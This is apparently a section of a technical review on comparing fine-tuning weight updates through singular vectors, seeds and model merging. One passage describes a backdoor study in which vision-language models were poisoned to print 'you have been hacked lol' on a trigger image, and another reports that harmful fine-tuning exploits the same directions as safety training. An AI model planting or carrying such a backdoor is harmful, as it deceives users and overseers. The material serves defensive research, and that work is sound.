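All the runs in the table share a seed. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated a run with a second seed but the same objective and data, the first right singular vectors had an agreement of only 0.07, while the first left singular vectors still had an agreement of 0.99.

The cause is how LoRA starts. The update is $\Delta W=BA$, where $A$ begins as a random matrix that depends on the seed and $B$ begins at zero. Let $G$ be the gradient for the full weight matrix. The gradients for the two factors are

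$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=GA^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=B^\top G.$$

At the first step $B$ is zero, so $A$ has no gradient and doesn't move. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,G A^\top A.$$

The left singular vectors of this update come from the output side of $G$, which depends on the task. The right singular vectors are combinations of the 32 random rows of $A$. $A$ starts to change once $B$ is nonzero, but slowly, because its gradient is proportional to $B$.

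A rank-1 example shows how two such updates can do the same job. Suppose the task needs the extra output $b$ whenever the input is $(1,\,1)$. One seed starts with $A=(1,\,0)$ and the other with $A=(0,\,1)$. If only $B$ changes, training arrives at

$$\Delta W_1=b\,(1,\;0),\qquad \Delta W_2=b\,(0,\;1).$$

The right singular vectors are perpendicular, so the corresponding-angle score is 0. Yet both updates produce $b$ for the input $(1,\,1)$, and so does their average. The two updates differ only on inputs the task doesn't contain, such as $(1,\,-1)$.

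The measurements fit this account. If the leading piece dominates each update, the cosine between the two whole updates should be about $0.99\times0.07\approx0.07$, which is what Nikolich and colleagues found at their lowest learning rate. At a learning rate a hundred times higher, where $A$ moves further from its random start, the cosine was 0.36. The two runs also seem to have reached the same solution, because interpolating between their weights hardly increased the loss.

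Other papers have found the same pattern. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared LoRA updates from 15 seeds and found an average cosine of 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned image-text models and found cosines of 0.14 to 0.24 between updates from different seeds, but 0.93 to 0.97 between their effects on how the model matched images to text.

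Reusing a seed, by contrast, can make runs on different tasks agree. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA on four language tasks, including detecting paraphrases and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The trained $A$ matrices were similar across tasks when all four runs started from the same $A$, but dissimilar even on a single task when the runs started from different random matrices. The $B$ matrices depended on the task instead. Zhu and colleagues also found that a random $A$ that never changes works nearly as well as a trained one, so the rows of $A$ are weak evidence of what a model has learned.

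If both models used LoRA, this is a serious problem for scores built on right singular vectors, such as Hu and colleagues'. Two models trained identically except for the seed could score 0.07, which is below 0.1, the lowest threshold Hu and colleagues tried. If the models share a starting matrix, the right singular vectors of even unrelated updates lie in the same 32 dimensions, where the expected absolute cosine between random directions is 0.14, already above that threshold. Subspace overlap has the same problem. With a shared starting matrix and ten vectors from each update, the chance level is 10/32, or 0.31, instead of about 0.004.

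A shared start can't account for all of the agreement in the table, because it raises the chance level only to 0.14, and the first right singular vectors agreed at 0.99. The runs also had the same solutions as input, which matters in full fine-tuning too.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning has no random matrix $A$, so the right singular vectors are free to follow the inputs. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, then repeated each run with a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data. These are the overlaps between the leading 16 left singular vectors:

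| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| same kind of data, different seed | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The right singular vectors gave the same ordering, with even smaller overlaps between runs on different kinds of data. So the near-total loss of agreement on the input side seems specific to LoRA, and right singular vectors can carry information about the training data after full fine-tuning. But even the repeated runs overlapped by only a quarter to a half, so a low score between two fully fine-tuned models is weak evidence that they learned different things.

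Altaf also produced strong agreement between the updates of two models, only one of which had learned a preference. The first was trained with DPO on pairs of answers with real preference labels. The control used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no net preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is chance. The leading left subspaces of the two updates still overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between the first run and a repeat with a new seed.

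The signed cosine between whole updates did separate the real runs from the control. It was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.040 between the first real run and the control, which trained on the same pairs. Between the second real run and the control, which shared only 16% of their pairs, it was 0.001. There was only one control run, on one model, so the exact values may not be typical. But the example shows that two updates can use much the same directions because they come from the same text and training method, even if only one model learned the task.

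### How the average input can set the first right singular vector

The gradient of a linear layer gives one reason that similar text could produce similar right singular vectors. Only indirect measurements bear on the derivation below.

Let $x_t$ be the layer's input for token $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the output error, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight matrix is

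$$G=\sum_t \delta_t\,x_t^\top.$$

If all the inputs have a large component in common, that component can dominate the sum whatever the task is.

Take a layer with one output and two training inputs, $(3,\,1)$ and $(3,\,-1)$. Their average is $(3,\,0)$. With one output, the gradient is a single row, and its direction is the right singular vector. Three pairs of output errors give:

| Errors on the two inputs | Gradient | Direction |
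|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $(6,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ |
| 2 and 0.5 | $(7.5,\,1.5)$ | $(0.98,\,0.20)$ |
| 1 and −1 | $(0,\,2)$ | $(0,\,1)$ |

The first two rows could be two different tasks, and their directions have a cosine of 0.98. If the layer had a second output and the second task changed only that output, the left singular vectors would be perpendicular, but the right ones would still have a cosine of 0.98. In the third row, the errors have opposite signs, so the common component cancels and the direction depends only on how the inputs differ.

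The general form is an exact identity, which Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, use to make low-precision training more stable. With $n$ tokens, average input $\bar x$ and average error $\bar\delta$,

$$G=n\,\bar\delta\,\bar x^\top+\sum_t(\delta_t-\bar\delta)(x_t-\bar x)^\top.$$

The first term always has the average input as its right singular vector. Its size depends on both averages, so it disappears if the errors average to zero.

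Cao and colleagues measured both sides while pretraining a Qwen3-0.6B model. The inputs do have a large common component: in a late MLP layer, the average input had a cosine of nearly 0.99 with the leading right singular vector of all the inputs together. The average output error was much weaker, which should limit the effect. It may not remove it, however. Suppose a layer has two outputs, with errors of 1 and 1 on the first and 1 and −1 on the second. The gradient is then

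$$G=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its leading right singular vector is still $(1,\,0)$. The errors would have to cancel for most outputs before the average input lost its lead.

In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) proved a related result for two-layer networks. When the inputs vary strongly along one direction, the first layer's gradient is close to a sum of at most two rank-one matrices. One depends on the errors and the rest of the data, and the other aligns with the dominant direction. Which is larger depends on the strength of that direction, the activation function and the network's scaling. This supports the general idea, but transformers are much more complicated.

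If an update responds mainly to a component that every input contains, it should push nearly every token along the same output direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports something close to this for LoRA. The vectors an adapter added at different tokens were almost always nearly parallel or exactly opposed, both on its training data and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

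The derivation might also explain a result that puzzled Altaf. Training on Wikipedia text with the words in random order gave the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the squared size in a single direction for Qwen and 21% for SmolLM2, compared with 4% and 10% for ordinary Wikipedia text. A model can learn little from scrambled text beyond how common each word is, so it should make roughly the same adjustment whatever the input, which is what an update built on the average input does. Altaf didn't compare the right singular vectors with the average input, so this is a guess.

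*Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) shows that AdamW's rescaling makes each entry of the weight matrix move by roughly the same amount, and only the sign of its change depends on the gradient. For a single input $x$, the right singular vector is therefore $\mathrm{sign}(x)$ instead of $x$. This can reduce agreement. For example, errors of 2 and 0.5 give the gradient $(7.5,\,1.5)$, and errors of 0.5 and 2 give $(7.5,\,-1.5)$. These gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but their signs, $(1,\,1)$ and $(1,\,-1)$, are perpendicular. In a wide layer, entries whose average input is large compared with its variation should mostly keep the same sign for both tasks, so some agreement would probably remain.

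A direct test would be fairly easy. Run the common ancestor on ordinary text, record the average input $\bar x$ to each weight matrix, and compute its cosine with the first right singular vector of each task matrix. If the cosines are high, remove that direction from both task matrices and score the layers again:

$$\Delta W' = \Delta W\left(I-\frac{\bar x\,\bar x^\top}{\|\bar x\|^2}\right).$$

With AdamW, $\mathrm{sign}(\bar x)$ is also worth trying. A layer whose score falls sharply after this step was selected because it responds to text in general.

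### Different weight changes for the same subject

Two models can also train on the same subject and end up with nearly unrelated updates. Nikolich and colleagues trained another copy of their model with online GRPO, which samples new solutions from the model as it learns. The resulting update had a cosine of 0.025 with the SFT update, while the offline GRPO update had a cosine of about 0.74 with it. The online GRPO update had a cosine of −0.16 with the update from online DAPO, a close variant of the same method.

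The online GRPO model solved 93.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the SFT model solved 87.6%. Neither improved on the original model's 94.0%, so these scores don't establish that the cosine missed a shared skill. The SFT model learned to imitate another model's solutions, while the online model trained on its own solutions and changed its weights about a tenth as much. Nikolich and colleagues report only the cosine between the whole updates for this comparison, and the singular vectors on one side could agree more than that suggests. Still, anyone looking for "the maths layers" by comparing an SFT model with an online GRPO model could easily find no agreement. The two-seed experiment is a clearer example of a false negative, because both runs had the same data and objective and reached equivalent solutions.

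Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, trained LoRA adapters on translations of the same examples, one adapter in English and one in another language. They then moved from one adapter's weights to the other's in ten equal steps and tested the model in the non-English language at each step. They count two adapters as linearly connected if accuracy doesn't dip along the way and the English adapter does as well as the other one.

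Adapters for answering questions about a text, or for judging whether one sentence follows from another, were mostly connected, but maths adapters mostly weren't. In the worst case, Qwen3-8B in Swahili, accuracy fell up to 16 points below a straight line between the accuracies of the two endpoints. Lee and colleagues used one seed throughout, so different random starting matrices are unlikely to be the cause.

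The maths result comes from only four combinations of model and language: Llama 3.1-8B in Bengali, and Qwen3-8B in Bengali, Swahili and Thai. Lee and colleagues excluded the other 23 because training in the target language made the original model worse at maths. Each maths test also has only 250 problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and taking the largest dip among nine positions along the path exaggerates the dip's size. The smallest of the four dips, 6 points, could be mostly noise. The other two tasks had 1,190 and 5,000 test questions per language, so their paths would look smoother even if nothing else differed. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, also failed to connect in most of eight languages, but its average dip was only 3 points.

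To locate the problem, Lee and colleagues then trained the English adapter further on 500 maths problems in the target language, changing only the first, middle or last third of the layers. Training the first or middle third connected most of the pairs, and training the last third helped least. They infer that the English adapter is weaker at reading the language and combining meanings than at producing the answer. The evidence is weaker when the extra training uses no data in the target language. Further English maths training in the middle third raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 47.8%, but the whole gain came from Qwen3-8B in Bengali, and accuracy fell slightly in the other three cases.

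These results don't measure singular vectors directly, and the two kinds of comparison can disagree. For example, Nikolich and colleagues' two seeds had almost perpendicular right singular vectors but no barrier between them. Still, the maths adapters show that training on the same problems in another language can produce weights that don't combine well. The gap between a text-only maths model and a vision-language model could be at least as large.

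### Checks on a high or low score

The simplest check is to repeat the fine-tuning with a new seed and score the layers again. If different matrices score highest, the selection depends on the run. Repeating the fine-tuning can take little compute for small models. Each of Altaf's runs on instructions, Wikipedia or code took less than four hours on one GPU with 6 GB of memory. Researchers who only have a released model can't repeat its training, but they can score the receiver against several maths models with the same ancestor.

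According to *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026), the distance between LoRA adapters trained with different seeds mostly reflects their random starting matrices, so it is not a valid noise floor for comparing adapters. It's better to run both adapted models on the same text and compare how their outputs changed. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), included a seed control that compared the subspaces from different seeds with those of random matrices.

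Scoring both the left and the right singular vectors helps distinguish the causes. A large average input or a shared LoRA initialization would produce high agreement between the right singular vectors and low agreement between the left ones. The reverse pattern suggests that the LoRA runs used different seeds.

The last check is a baseline from a third model fine-tuned on something unrelated to maths. This model should share the donor's ancestor, training method, amount of training and, for LoRA, starting matrix. For SmolLM2, Altaf found that the overlap between instruction and Wikipedia training was about a fifth of the overlap between two instruction runs, after subtracting the chance level from both. For Qwen, it was nearly two thirds. A researcher who compared two Qwen models without this control would attribute their overlap to shared training data, even though most of it also appears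 between unrelated runs.

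## Whether shared directions mean a shared skill

If two models' task matrices agree in some layer, and neither a shared seed nor the average input explains the agreement, it can still be interpreted in two opposite ways.

On the shared-skill reading, which Hu and colleagues adopt, both models learned the same skill by changing the same weights, so the layers where they agree carry that skill. On the general-learning reading, fine-tuning the model on almost any data changes some of the same directions. Each model's particular skill then lies in the directions that the other model lacks, and a high score is not evidence of a maths skill.

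The score can't tell these apart. Let the donor and the receiver have the task matrices

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The donor and the receiver both respond most strongly to the first input, so the corresponding-angle score is 1. The shared direction could encode maths, or it could encode a habit such as answering in full sentences. In the second case, the donor's maths could be in its second direction, where the receiver has nothing. A successful merge doesn't show which is true, because IP-Merging adds all of the donor's directions once the leading ones match, so the maths would be transferred in both cases.

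### The case for each reading

The best argument for the shared-skill reading is that overlap tends to follow the content of the tasks. In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers fine-tuned from the same CLIP model by measuring how much of one task matrix survives projection onto the leading left singular vectors of another. Overlap was high within two groups: the digit and traffic-sign datasets that Ilharco and colleagues had already found to be alike, and two sets of satellite images. Classifiers for cars, textures and scenes overlapped less with the rest. The calculation compares only weights, not images, so these groups probably appear because similar tasks change similar weights.

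Language models show a similar pattern. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, fine-tuned every weight of Qwen3.5-4B on transcripts of nine word and grid games. They trained 15 models, one for each role, such as the clue-giver in Taboo. They measured how much the roles' top five right singular vectors overlapped in each of the 96 MLP matrices. The overlap averaged 0.406 for two roles in the same game and 0.239 for roles in different games, and the same-game average was higher in all 96 matrices.

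The same numbers also support the general-learning reading. The chance level is 0.0015, so models trained on different games overlap about 160 times as much as random subspaces do, and their overlap is 59% of the same-game figure. Some of the remaining difference may come from vocabulary, since models trained on the two roles in a game learn from the same kind of conversation.

The game scores suggest what unrelated models might share. In one game, a player answers another player's questions with "yes" or "no". All 15 models improved at this role by 77 to 90 points, including one trained only on Wordle. The model trained on the role gained 90. The original model was probably failing at something basic, such as keeping to the required format, and training on almost any game fixed it. The directions that produce this improvement would be useful and shared across models, but they would have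 little to do with the skill each game requires.

General learning could also plausibly produce shared directions. The error signal reaches a weight matrix by travelling backwards through all the later layers, which amplify some directions and damp others. Even unrelated tasks share those pretrained layers, so their updates may favour the same output directions because changes along them have a large effect on what the model writes.

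### Maths, harmful answers and safety training

Ponkshe and colleagues tested something close to the general-learning reading in a study of safety. Earlier defences assumed that safety training changes a model along identifiable directions, which later fine-tuning could avoid. If so, those directions should affect harmful behaviour but not mathematical performance.

They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and three sizes of Qwen2.5. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from those of the developer's aligned version, which was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and called the difference the alignment update. They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset.

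The main experiment keeps only the part of a new update that lies in the leading directions of the alignment update:

$$W=W_{\text{aligned}}+P_k\,\Delta W,$$

where $P_k$ projects onto the alignment update's top $k$ left singular vectors. One control uses $k$ singular vectors drawn at random from the same alignment update. Another takes its directions from a random matrix. All three choices kept about the same share of the new update's energy, so neither the maths update nor the harmful one was concentrated in the leading alignment directions.

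Their effects on behaviour differed more. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, with the first control for comparison. Maths is percentage accuracy on GSM8K. Harmfulness is another model's rating of the answers, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Maths, before → full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
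|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading alignment directions amplify good and bad behaviour alike, and interpret them as directions in which the model is generally sensitive to change. Results from the two smallest models support this well. In the other three, the leading quarter made the harmful update clearly more effective, but it raised or lowered maths accuracy by only a point compared with random directions. Maths training had improved those models by just 7 to 11 points, so a modest advantage could easily go undetected. Still, the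 alignment directions could matter somewhat more for safety than for maths in the larger models.

They also trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the leading alignment directions from the resulting update. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the directions from one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 1.5B didn't separate the two in any of the ten layers they tried. General knowledge and refusals of innocent questions hardly changed in the two models they checked, so removing the directions hadn't damaged the models in general.

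### Which updates overlap most

Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the updates with one another. The strongest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful update. The alignment update and the harmful update did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any of the five models. If safety had its own subspace, those two should overlap most, because one largely undoes the other and reversing the sign of an update doesn't change its subspace.

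The training history could explain much of this. The maths and harmful runs both started from the aligned model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. Two short runs with the same starting point and settings should produce updates that are more similar to each other than to the alignment update, whatever data they use.

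A further comparison removes some of these differences. Ponkshe and colleagues made their own safety-tuned models by training the base models on the harmless answers in BeaverTails. The safety and harmful runs then had the same settings and similar questions, and differed mainly in the answers. Yet the safety update overlapped much more with the maths update than with the harmful one. This result is hard to reconcile with the shared-skill reading, and similar text wouldn't produce it either.

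This comparison has two weaknesses. At the batch size used, the harmful run lasted about 125 steps and the maths run about 625, so the harmful update may have overlapped less because it had less time to develop. The safety tuning was also weak. It lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scores 1.74, so the safety update may have consisted largely of general learning. However, safety-tuning Llama 3.2 1B with DPO instead produced the same pattern.

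The experiments are good evidence against defences that treat the leading directions of an alignment update as belonging to safety alone. They don't rule out a narrower safety mechanism. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find a direction in a particular model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses, but they object to the stronger claim that a stable subspace of the weights holds safety and nothing else.

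The most relevant result for mathematics is the overlap between the maths and harmful updates. If a maths model's update overlaps that much with the update from a model trained to give harmful answers, its overlap with LLaVA's may have nothing to do with maths. But Ponkshe and colleagues didn't compare two separate maths updates. Those might overlap far more than the maths and harmful updates do, and the excess could then still indicate a shared skill.

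### Scaling down or separating what models share

Some methods for merging models treat overlap as common content that needs special handling. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, argue that simple addition counts such content repeatedly. In the example above,

$$A+B=\begin{pmatrix}6&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shared direction was three times as strong as each model's private direction, and is now six times as strong.

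To detect this, Li and colleagues take each output direction $u$ of the merged matrix and compute $a_i=u^\top\Delta W_i$, the input pattern that task $i$ connects to that output. They compare it with the merged matrix's own pattern:

$$s_i=\frac{\langle a_{\text{merged}},\,a_i\rangle}{\|a_i\|^2}.$$

For the shared direction, $a_A=(3,0,0)$ and $a_{\text{merged}}=(6,0,0)$, so $s_A=2$. The merged model produces twice the effect the donor had by itself, and halving the singular value corrects this. On real models, correcting only the singular values this way improved ordinary task arithmetic by 13.0%.

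Li and colleagues call the overlapping content "shared knowledge", but their result doesn't depend on what that content is, because doubling a formatting habit would do as much harm as doubling a shared skill. The result is more of a problem for IP-Merging, which adds the donor's changes where the receiver already has a similar leading input direction. If the outputs are also similar, the merge strengthens an effect the receiver already had, and any skill the receiver lacks has to come from the donor's other directions.

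Marczak and colleagues separate common content from task-specific content. They add up the task matrices and keep the sum's strongest directions as the common subspace, which by default fills 80% of the available places. They then remove the common part from each task matrix and fill the remaining places with the strongest directions left in each. They make all the directions perpendicular to one another and give them equal strength.

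Reserving places for task-specific directions helped more when there were more image tasks. With a mid-sized CLIP model, it raised average accuracy from 90.6% to 91.1% on 8 tasks and from 79.6% to 82.4% on 20. This fits the idea that some of each skill lies outside what the models share. But when Marczak and colleagues merged seven or eight language tasks, accuracy was about half a point lower with the task-specific directions than without them. Either those tasks had little that was specific to them, or the common subspace was large enough to include it. Even the "common" directions aren't necessarily shared, because a single task with a very large update can supply the strongest directions in the sum.

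### Overlap that helps and overlap that does damage

Overlap can have opposite effects depending on the donor. In *GLOBA*, Liu, Li and Zhou (2026) rewrote the task matrices of two Llama 2 models in a common set of input and output directions, so that each entry gives the strength of the connection between one input direction and one output direction. They then divided the changes into types, according to whether the two models used the same inputs, the same outputs or both. They discarded the weakest entries and added one type at a time from a donor to a maths model, WizardMath-7B.

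The table shows maths accuracy on GSM8K for two donors. The last column shows the merged model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The instruction model itself scores 41.9% on this test.

| Part of the donor's change added | Maths, code donor (%) | Maths, instruction donor (%) | Instructions, instruction donor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.6 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| nothing in common | 51.5 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
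| same inputs only | 47.5 | 51.3 | 17.1 |
| same outputs only | 43.1 | 52.2 | 18.7 |
| both, but connected differently | 48.3 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| same connection, same sign | 5.4 | 52.0 | 16.6 |
| same connection, opposite sign | 0.0 | 44.4 | 16.3 |
| all parts | 43.1 | 45.6 | 38.6 |

Changes to the same connection with the same sign are the closest this table comes to real agreement. Those from the code donor nearly destroyed the model's maths ability, while those from the instruction donor raised its maths score by almost 3 points. So strong agreement doesn't guarantee a safe merge, let alone show that the two models share a skill.

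The second row is a problem for the general-learning reading. If a model's particular skill lay in the directions it doesn't share, adding only those directions should transfer the skill. Adding them left the maths model's maths ability intact, as Liu and colleagues had predicted, but barely improved its ability to follow instructions. Every kind of overlapping change transferred more. The unshared part may simply have been small, however, and Liu and colleagues don't report its size.

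There are reasons not to rely heavily on any single row. Adding the same-sign entries from the code donor alone reduced the maths score to 5.4%, but adding them with everything else left it at 43.1%. The parts evidently depend on one another, so adding only some of them can do damage simply because the change is incomplete. Liu and colleagues also mention that the code model's weight changes are unusually large.

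The common set of directions may be partly arbitrary too. To construct it, they put both models' singular vectors side by side in one matrix and decompose that. For square task matrices of full rank, $U_1$ and $U_2$ each contain a complete set of perpendicular directions, so

$$[\,U_1\;\;U_2\,][\,U_1\;\;U_2\,]^\top=U_1U_1^\top+U_2U_2^\top=2I.$$

All the singular values are then equal, so any set of perpendicular directions is a valid answer. The paper's description doesn't mention shortening the lists of vectors first. Without that step, the type a change belongs to could depend on which directions the software happens to return.

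### A planted behaviour in the direction that doesn't match

An experiment with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data, gives stronger support to the general-learning reading. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "you have been hacked lol" when an image contained a trigger and to describe the image normally otherwise. In most of the experiments, they trained only the adapter, the small set of layers that connects the image encoder to the language model.

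Yang and colleagues compared the weight changes of a backdoored LLaVA model with those of a model trained on clean data, using the principal angles between the top five right singular vectors. Most angles were below 30 degrees, but one was above 70. The pattern was the same for six kinds of attack. When they removed the unmatched direction, the attack's success rate, which had been nearly 100% in most cases, fell to zero.

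This test shows that the unmatched direction is necessary for the backdoor, but it is not sufficient. Keeping that direction and discarding the rest of the update restored the backdoor only weakly, so the planted behaviour evidently needed the shared directions as well. A skill could likewise depend on both shared and unshared directions, so asking which kind holds the skill may be too simple.

A defender wouldn't normally have a clean model for comparison, so Yang and colleagues made a rough substitute by briefly training the original adapter on clean examples. Two training steps with eight examples each were enough to find almost the same unmatched direction, with a cosine above 0.97. The shared directions therefore appear before the model could have learned much from the new data, as we would expect if they are simply the directions in which this kind of training first moves the weights.

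The shared-skill reading can also explain part of the experiment. Both models had trained to describe images, so the directions they share may carry that ability. Yang and colleagues also applied their method to a clean model, removing the directions it didn't share with the briefly trained one. Its standard caption score rose from 125 to 133.

The unmatched direction could be meaningful here because the comparison model had the same task and the same kind of data, but no backdoor. A maths model and a vision-language model differ in many ways, and a direction found in only one could come from any of these differences. A closer equivalent would compare the maths model with one trained on similar text without the maths. Such a search would also need more than the strongest direction. Several backdoors survived removal with only the top three directions, but none survived with the top ten.

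### Whether overlap predicts transfer or merging success

If shared directions mean a shared skill, models that overlap more should help each other more. Marczak and colleagues report the strongest correlation of this kind. For each image task, they measured how much of its task matrix lay in the leading directions of the merged matrix, and what share of fine-tuning's accuracy gain the merged model kept. The correlation between the two was 0.94. The ordinary cosine between the task vector and the merged vector showed no clear relationship with accuracy.

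However, the merged matrix contains the task's own update, so the two quantities may be related even if the tasks share nothing. Suppose we add two perpendicular updates, one 30 times as strong as the other. The merged matrix's leading direction is then that of the stronger update. That task has perfect alignment and would probably keep its accuracy, while the weaker task has none and would probably lose it. The real updates are less unequal, and the groups of similar tasks did best, but the correlation reflects both the similarity between tasks and the sizes of their updates.

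Momentè and colleagues compared overlap with actual transfer between their game-playing models. They trained a model on one role, had it play another, and subtracted the original model's score. These are their results for five pairs, in points:

| Role A | Role B | Overlap | Trained on A, playing B | Trained on B, playing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| describing a grid to be drawn | working out whether two grids match | 0.447 | +10.0 | +6.9 |
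| giving clues in Taboo | guessing in Taboo | 0.357 | −13.3 | −12.5 |
| describing a grid to be drawn | describing a grid to be picked out | 0.165 | +20.0 | −12.9 |
| working out whether two grids match | picking out a described grid | 0.133 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| describing a grid to be drawn | picking out a described grid | 0.127 | 0.0 | +3.7 |

In the pair with the most overlap, each role helped the other, but the two Taboo roles, which overlapped nearly as much, made each other worse. The largest gain came from a pair that overlapped less than the average for unrelated games, even though both roles involve describing a grid to someone else. In the other direction, training on the second role hurt performance on the first. No symmetric measure, including the corresponding-angle score, can predict both results, because it gives the pair the same number whichever model is the donor.

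However, Momentè and colleagues show only five of the 105 possible pairs of roles, which they consider representative, and give no correlation for the whole set. They held out about 20 games per role for testing, so a difference of 5 points may come from a single game. The results make a close relationship between overlap and transfer unlikely, but a moderate one could easily go undetected.

Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between overlap alone and merging success across 190 pairs of image classifiers. They also combined all 28 of their measures in a weighted sum and tested it on pairs that included a task left out when fitting the weights. Its predictions correlated with the true results at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the version of CLIP. The overlap of the top ten right singular vectors had a positive weight for every method and both versions, so Zhou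 and colleagues describe such overlap as a necessary condition for successful merging.

A measure's weight depends on the other measures in the sum, so a positive weight alone does not show that high overlap predicts success. For one merging method, the overlap of the ten strongest right singular vectors had a weight of 0.014, and the overlap of the ten weakest had a weight of −0.015. The formula therefore favours pairs that share more of their strong directions than of their weak ones, rather than pairs with high overlap in general. On its own, each overlap correlated slightly negatively with success for that method.

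Zhou and colleagues also removed whole groups of measures and refitted the sum. Without the six measures based on singular values and subspaces, the average correlation fell by 0.045 for one version of CLIP and 0.014 for the other. Without the six that compare the models' gradients, which require running the models on data, it fell by 0.149 and 0.131. Most of the 0.045 drop came from one merging method, TIES, and the subspace measures added almost nothing for the other four methods.

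Like Zhou and colleagues, the other two studies average overlap over many matrices, so none of the three tests the narrower claim behind IP-Merging, that merging works better in the matrices where two models agree. A test would merge one matrix or small group of matrices at a time and compare the gain with the overlap there. Momentè and colleagues already have the overlaps for 96 matrices in each pair of models, so they would only need to merge the models and have the merged models play the games.

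## Working with single directions instead of whole layers

When IP-Merging selects a task matrix, it adds thousands of directions at once. Some may carry the skill, some may do nothing, and some may damage the receiver's vision. Several methods therefore work with individual singular directions, which lets researchers ask how few directions a skill needs and whether those directions serve anything else.

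### Keeping only the strongest directions

Gargiulo and colleagues used SVD to compress task vectors. For $T$ tasks, their method stores only the strongest $1/T$ of the directions in each task matrix. With 20 tasks, that is 5% of the directions. These take up about 10% of the original space in a square matrix, because each direction needs two stored vectors. To process an input, the user must know which task it belongs to and add that task's directions to the pretrained weights.

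Compressing the task matrices hardly changed accuracy. The smallest CLIP image classifier tested averaged 91.4% on the 20 tasks with full matrices and 90.6% with compressed ones, so it kept 99% of its accuracy. The pretrained model already scored 56.1%, so a stricter measure is the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that remained, which was about 98%.

The leading directions are therefore sufficient for these tasks, in the sense used in the grafting experiments. But the compression results don't show that the directions are specific to each task, because each task's directions were tested only on that task. The directions that suffice for traffic signs might improve digit recognition just as much.

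The tasks' leading directions seem to interfere with each other when the compressed matrices are merged. When Gargiulo and colleagues added up the truncated matrices of eight tasks, the merged model kept 75.2% of the separate models' accuracy, slightly less than the 76.5% it kept without truncation. When they first replaced the retained directions with the nearest set of mutually perpendicular ones, it kept 92.3%. This step would have changed nothing if the directions had already been perpendicular. But even random subspaces that each fill an eighth of the space overlap by 0.125, so the gain doesn't prove that the tasks have content in common.

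Some language models need even fewer directions, depending on how they learned. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models trained with reinforcement learning and kept only the leading direction of each weight change, scaled up to the size of the whole change. The reduced models averaged about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning problems. (The abstract calls this 99% of the gains, but the measure is a ratio of accuracies. If training raises a score from 60% to 80%, a model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the accuracy and 96% of the gain.)

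Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation (imitating another model's outputs) needed many more directions. This complicates the use of the corresponding-angle score, because two of the donors that Hu and colleagues used, ToRA-Code and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, learned by imitation. The leading direction may summarize a reinforcement-learning update well but miss most of what these two models learned.

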